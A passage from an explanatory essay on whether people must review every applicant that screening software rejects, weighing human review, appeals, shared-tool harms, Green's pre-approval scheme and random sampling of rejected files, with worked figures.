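Hearing an applicant's reasons and answering for the result may therefore be jobs for different people. In Ana's city, a caseworker could hear her appeal, while the officials who chose the tool and set staffing levels should answer for the 300 deserving households it missed. Neither job requires anyone to read all 8,000 unread files.

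### Can software do either?

An online form with no space for an explanation can't take one into account, but the city could add one. Software can recalculate a score from a corrected tax record, and a language model can read an applicant's account of two years out of work. The third premise is therefore true of many screening tools, but not of software in general.

Huq argues that human decisions are not reliably more transparent than machine ones. Crootof and colleagues respond that societies have developed ways to question human decision-makers and find faults in their reasoning, however opaque the human mind is. For example, a tribunal can ask a manager why she preferred one candidate to another and compare her answer with her notes.

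The third premise is right that software can't answer for a result by losing a job or paying compensation. But the organisation using it can be held to account, whether or not one of its employees read the file.

### Would considering everyone help?

People can remove many of a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they didn't respond, take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewers still let through many false accusations. The two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show exactly how many errors the reviewers removed.

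Green describes an old difficulty with staff review of software predictions. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to recognise when it is wrong, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

Reviewers can also undermine an organisation's purpose in choosing a tool. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) proves that an organisation that fails to account for its reviewers' changes when choosing a tool may choose the wrong one for its goals, even if reviewers may alter only a small share of recommendations. Suppose the graduate scheme's tool selects 500 women and 500 men. If managers replace 50 of the women with men from further down the list, they alter only 1 per cent of the 10,000 recommendations, but the shortlist now has 450 women and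 550 men.

The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one stated. People who are screened out should be able to learn what counted against them, find someone who will defend it, and be heard in time if they have something to add, but none of this requires a person to read every file.

### When every employer uses the same tool

So far Ben has lost one job. If every employer used the same tool, one mistake could keep him from being hired anywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that this difference matters morally.

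They call a criterion arbitrary if it doesn't serve even the employer's own aims. In their view, an employer that uses one doesn't wrong the people it rejects unless it also discriminates or breaks a promise. But if many employers apply the same criterion, they shut someone out of much of working life. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary criterion can't provide.

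Suppose ten employers each use a tool that rejects 30 per cent of suitable applicants. If the tools' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is about 6 in a million. If the employers share one score and one cut-off, the chance is 30 per cent.

Hedden and Raghavan respond that the number of jobs is limited. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people are left without work whether the employers use one tool or ninety. A shared ranking also doesn't shut out everyone the first employer rejects, because the second employer chooses the best of those who remain. Using different tools would let more people pass at least one screening, but it wouldn't create more jobs.

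A shared tool might still leave out the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent tool takes account of new qualifications and recent work, and that people can also be excluded repeatedly when employers use different tools. For example, suppose two employers have one post each, and A, B and C apply to both. The first employer ranks them A, B, C and hires A. The second ranks them C, B, A and hires C. The next year both rankings reverse, so the first employer hires C, the second hires A, and B misses out again. If both employers had used the first ranking and then reversed it, C would have missed out in the first year and A in the second.

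A shared tool can be more or less likely than a mixture of tools to exclude a whole racial or other social group, depending on the tools available. If every tool ranks some group at the bottom, a shared tool will exclude a group, while a mixture may give someone from each group a job. If none is that biased, a shared tool cannot exclude an entire group, though a mixture still might by chance. Discrimination may also be easier to detect when all the results come from one ranking.

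If employers fill a fixed number of posts, the reply refutes the claim that shared tools must leave more people unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that employers competing for the same candidates might leave some posts empty. The assumption of a fixed number is often less plausible outside hiring. Banks and parole boards have no set number of places to fill, so a shared error can increase the number of people they refuse.

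Ben's own complaint also still holds, because he can accept that somebody must go without a job but object to one mistake about him counting against him repeatedly. This could happen when pymetrics reused a poor game result for 330 days.

Creel favours adding randomness to the screening, and she and Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Either measure could spread the mistakes among different people without anyone reading more applications, so reading them all isn't the obvious remedy.

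### Four responses

Reviewing every refusal is the only response that guarantees a person will consider each of the 150 suitable applicants. The case for it is strongest where refusals are few and hard to reverse. Louisiana's board used to hold almost 900 hearings a year, so it could probably have heard the 70 or more prisoners whose hearings it cancelled because of their risk scores.

For the graduate scheme, having a person consider everyone who is screened out means 450 hours of hurried reading. If the readers recognise 90 per cent of the suitable people and mistakenly pass 5 per cent of the others, they will pass 135 suitable applicants and about 440 unsuitable ones. Someone will then have to interview or re-screen nearly 580 people.

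The employer could instead admit that software makes the decision, give applicants notice and reasons, and let them appeal to a person. This is more honest than a token review, and it lets staff focus on people who have something to add. Ben, for example, could explain why he spent two years out of work, which the employer doesn't know. If 5 per cent of the 9,000 appealed and each appeal took 20 minutes, the employer would need 150 hours, a third of the time it would take to skim every file.

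But appeals help only those who make them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that appeals can also increase the number of errors. If those who appeal are mostly wealthy parents contesting their children's deservedly low grades, fallible reviewers may wrongly raise some of those grades. The article concludes that review should also cover the tool's overall performance. An employer that relies on appeals therefore needs some way to check the decisions about people who did not appeal.

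Green's response is a two-stage process for government agencies only. In the first stage, before anyone uses the tool, an agency would have to justify in writing why software belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was. For the rest, whether software is justified would depend on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool is one that rigorous tests show to be accurate and fair, and whose workings outsiders can inspect.

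| | Little judgement required | Much judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people, with software if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software if rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that they can. Green suggests testing the combination in a laboratory with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required such tests before use.

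In the second stage, the agency publishes its case and cannot use the tool until the public or an elected body approves. Green bases this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Departments must first publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting.

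The main advantage of this approach is that the agency has to prove its case before anyone is harmed. It also makes senior officials answer for the tool, so they can't easily blame a caseworker later. But approval by elected representatives offers little protection without that proof. Louisiana's legislators, for example, voted openly for the rule that took away Alexander's hearing.

Green's table also does not solve the shortage of reviewers. Deciding who gets a rent grant probably requires a good deal of individual judgement, so Ana's city would have to rely mainly on human reviewers, who can read only 2,000 of the 10,000 files. The city would need to hire more staff, narrow the eligibility rules or draw lots.

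The fourth response is to keep the tool advisory and regularly test whether it really is. Managers remain free to choose anyone, and the employer checks how often they choose people the tool ranked low. If they never do, the employer has to change the process or stop calling the tool advisory. At its best, this preserves human judgement and produces the kind of evidence that Austria's employment service couldn't give the courts.

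Withholding the advice or planting errors would show what managers do with the files they open, but testing the screening itself requires someone to read applications that the tool rejected.

### Reading a random sample of the rejected

Suppose the employer picks 300 of the 9,000 rejected applications at random. One in sixty is from a suitable person, so it can expect to find five:

300 × 150 / 9,000 = 5

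The number found would vary by chance, but more than nine times out of ten it would be between two and nine, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. At three minutes each, the reading takes 15 hours.

If the employer does find five, its best estimate is that 150 of the rejected applicants are suitable, but the sample is consistent with anything from about 50 to 350. Since the tool passed 350 suitable applicants, its miss rate could be anywhere between 12 and 50 per cent. Reading 1,200 applications would take 60 hours, and finding 20 suitable applicants among them would narrow the range to roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

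These figures assume that the readers make no mistakes, but even a low error rate can badly distort the estimate when suitable people are so rare. If readers wrongly approve just 2 per cent of the 295 unsuitable applicants, they add six false finds to the five real ones. The employer would then conclude that the tool had missed about 330 suitable people instead of 150. A second reader could check each apparent find with little extra work.

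Readers who know that the tool rejected an application may also tend to agree with the rejection. The employer can hide the scores and mix the 300 applications with others that the tool passed, though this means more applications to read. The employer still won't detect any prejudice that the readers and the tool share.

The sample is an inefficient way to find suitable applicants who were screened out. It gives Ben a 1-in-30 chance of a reading and leaves about 145 suitable applicants undiscovered. If one in ten of the applicants just below the cut-off is suitable, reading 300 of them would find 30 suitable people. But it would provide no information about suitable applicants whom the tool had ranked near the bottom, who may be its worst mistakes.

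The employer can divide its reading time between applications just below the cut-off and the rest of those rejected. It might read 200 of the 1,000 just below the cut-off and 100 of the remaining 8,000, choosing at random within each group. Each suitable applicant found in the first group then represents five people, and each one found in the second represents 80. If the readers find ten in the first group and one in the second, they would estimate that 10 × 5 + 1 × 80 = 130 suitable applicants were rejected. That estimate is very uncertain because 80 of the 130 come from a single application, but every rejected applicant had some chance of being read.

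The employer may also learn from the sample where to look next. If four of the five suitable applicants had spent time out of work, that would be too few to prove a fault in the tool, but enough to justify looking for other rejected applicants with a similar gap. If there were 600 of them, the employer could read all their applications in 30 hours.
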